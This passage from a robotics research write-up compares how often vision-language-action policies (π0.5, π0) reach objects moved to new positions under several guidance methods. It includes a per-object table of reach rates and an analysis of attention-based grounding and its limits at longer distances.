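Reach rates vary widely between the moved objects, which the average doesn't show. The table gives these rates in percent, from 50 runs per object. The last column is for Residual Semantic Steering, a form of guidance that uses its own fine-tuned version of π0.5.

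| Object | Distance moved | No correction | CAG | PSG | Residual Semantic Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange juice | 26 cm | 28 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| Alphabet soup | 18 cm | 42 | 10 | 84 | 98 |
| Butter | 22 cm | 50 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Chocolate pudding | 22 cm | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| BBQ sauce | 22 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Ketchup | 38 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues can explain why PSG, which amplifies grounding that the policy already has, fails for the BBQ sauce. Their attention measurements suggest that π0.5 cannot match the name "BBQ sauce" to the bottle but can match the names of the first four objects in the table, for which PSG added between 21 and 36 reaches in 50 runs. The same reasoning applies to π0, whose attention does not follow moved objects and for which PSG produced 6 reaches and no successes in 500 runs. These uneven results are stronger evidence for the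 two pathways than an improvement for every policy and every object would have been.

The BBQ sauce results also show that whether a failure can be corrected depends on the method. The fine-tuned policy reached the bottle in 98% of runs, so neither the arm nor the task made it unreachable. When the bottle moved only 12 cm, PSG raised π0.5's reach rate from 50% to 100%, perhaps because the arm passed close enough for the cameras to guide it. The butter and the BBQ sauce had moved to the suite's other target place, so reaching them is weaker evidence of grounding. In the five tasks without this problem, PSG still raised the reach rate from 14.0% to 46.4%.

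Attention to the name does not fully explain the results. In a separate test with ten objects at several new places, PSG reached the tomato sauce in every run at one place 27 cm from the sauce's old position, but in no run at another place the same distance away. Across all ten objects, PSG reached the object in 67 of 143 runs at distances of 20 to 30 cm, compared with 16 without correction, but in only 17 of 246 runs beyond 30 cm.

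To find out what was missing at long distances, Zhang and colleagues replaced the grounding effect with a push towards the object's true position, taken from the simulator. They tested this on objects from the Goal suite that had moved more than 30 cm. The reach rate rose from 50% with PSG to 81%, so much of the remaining failure to reach came from weak or inaccurate guidance towards the object. Task success rose only from 13% to 18%. The arm usually failed to finish the task even when it reached the right object, and a scene or instruction shortcut in choosing the object can't explain those failures.
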